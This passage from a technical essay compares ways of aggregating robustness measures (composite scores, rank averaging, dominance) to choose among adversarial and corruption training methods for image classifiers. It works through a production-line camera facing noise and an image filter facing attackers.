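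*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) treats this redundancy as a general problem in benchmark design and proposes weights that prevent near-copies of a test from gaining extra influence. The method requires measuring how similar the tests are. With only seven measures, it is simpler to pick one from each redundant pair before calculating anything.

The choice of attack can also change the ranking. AR under PGD-20 contributes 0.62 of CVaR's 4.80 points, but AutoAttack reduces that AR to zero. If the score used AutoAttack, CVaR would fall below PGD training.

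### Ranks instead of scores

Another approach ranks the methods on each measure and averages the ranks. Its main advantage is that rescaling the scores on one measure does not change the result. In a synthetic test in *What are the best systems?* (2022), doubling the scores on one task produced an error above 90% in a ranking based on means, but could not affect one based on ranks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight rank-based procedures from voting theory that can take a user's preferences into account.

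On the CIFAR-10 table, KL-PGD has the best average rank, 4.36, while standard training and uniform corruption training tie for second with 4.93. Standard training does so well because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between methods. Its AR of 0% is the lowest in the table, but it ranks only three places below AT-PR, which has 46.53%. Ranks also magnify trivial differences. *The Benchmark Lottery* describes a ranking method that reduces this problem by giving the same rank to all methods whose accuracy falls in the same one-point band.

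With average ranks, the order of two methods can also depend on which other methods are included. Removing AT-PR leaves the order of the rest unchanged, but removing CVaR breaks the tie for second place in favour of standard training. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable, because Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet three conditions at once: it ranks one option above another whenever every criterion does, the order of any two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and no single criterion always determines the result. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports that Zhang and Hardt (a different Zhang) applied the theorem to benchmarks and found a trade-off between task diversity and ranking stability.

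### Discarding methods that another method beats

A safer procedure starts by listing the measures that matter and discarding every dominated method. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on all of those measures and better on at least one. This step requires no weights or scaling, and whether one method dominates another doesn't depend on which other methods are in the table.

KL-PGD nearly dominates AT-PR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Of the measures compared earlier, AT-PR leads only on PR over correctly classified images, and only slightly. An evaluator who measures PR over all images can therefore discard AT-PR, although KL-PGD's 0.76-point lead under AutoAttack is too small to matter much.

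Suppose a general shortlist is based on clean accuracy, AR under AutoAttack, PR over all images at radii 0.03 and 0.12, and training time. KL-PGD then eliminates AT-PR, uniform corruption training eliminates CVaR, and TRADES eliminates ALP. ALP came third in the composite ranking because its small gaps added 1.44 points to its score, but TRADES has higher clean accuracy, AR and PR, and trains faster.

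Two more methods remain only because of very small advantages over TRADES. MART is three seconds per epoch faster but worse on every other measure. CLP has 0.06 points more AR, far less than the sampling error of about one point. Ignoring differences this small leaves standard training, corruption training, KL-PGD, PGD and TRADES.

The shortlist applies only to this dataset and network. KL-PGD also beats AT-PR on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10, by 4.9 points on clean accuracy and 1.9 points on AR under AutoAttack. With a VGG-19 on the same dataset, however, AT-PR leads by 2.9 points on clean accuracy and 1.3 points on AR, so KL-PGD no longer dominates it.

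### A camera facing sensor noise

Engineers choosing a model for a camera that sorts objects on a production line can leave out AR, because nobody gains from an error. They want the model that will be right most often at the noise levels they expect, so PR over all images is the main measure. Training time hardly matters, because even KL-PGD takes only 45 minutes for 100 epochs at PRBench's speeds.

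For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the engineers can use the earlier table of PR over all images to choose a method. If they measure noise with a standard deviation of about 4 grey levels (uniform noise of radius 0.03), either kind of corruption training is a good choice, and standard training is almost as good. At 12 levels (radius 0.08), Gaussian corruption training is clearly better. KL-PGD overtakes it at about 16 levels.

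Real noise varies, so suppose 90% of the images have noise of 4.4 levels and the other 10%, taken in poor light, have noise of 17.7 levels (radius 0.12). Gaussian corruption training would classify 91.5% of all images correctly, uniform corruption training 90.6%, standard training 87.8% and KL-PGD 86.8%. KL-PGD would be the best choice only if more than about 63% of the images had the stronger noise.

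Even then, the engineers should first try corruption training with stronger noise. PRBench's strongest test noise is much stronger than any noise used in training, so PRBench doesn't show how well training on such noise works. The final test should use noise recorded from the actual camera.

### A system facing an attacker

On a website that screens uploaded images for banned content, some users will alter their images to get past the filter, while most upload ordinary pictures and want them classified correctly. The main measures are therefore clean accuracy and AR under AutoAttack.

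Let q be the share of uploads that come from attackers, and let c be the cost of an error on an attacked image, counted in ordinary errors. The average cost per upload is

$$(1-q)(1-\text{clean accuracy}) + q\,c\,(1-AR)$$

TRADES has 4.2 points less clean accuracy than KL-PGD and 4.2 points more AR, so it is the better choice when qc is larger than about 1 − q. If 1% of uploads are attacks (q = 0.01), TRADES is best only if an error on an attacked image is more than about 99 times as harmful as an ordinary error (c > 99). At that attack rate, standard training is best if c is below about 16, and KL-PGD is best if c is between 16 and 99.

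PGD is never the best option, whatever the attack rate or the weight given to a successful attack, although no single method dominates it. KL-PGD is better when clean accuracy matters more, and TRADES is better when AR matters more. The weight at which TRADES overtakes KL-PGD depends on the network. For DeiT-Small, a transformer, a successful attack must count as about 173 ordinary errors, instead of 99.

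The calculation assumes that each attacker uploads only one image, but a persistent attacker can keep trying with different images. If the results were independent, at least one of five attacked images would cause an error 98% of the time with KL-PGD and 97% with TRADES. Against such an attacker, the choice between the two methods makes little difference, and the website would do better to limit repeated uploads and have people review suspicious ones.
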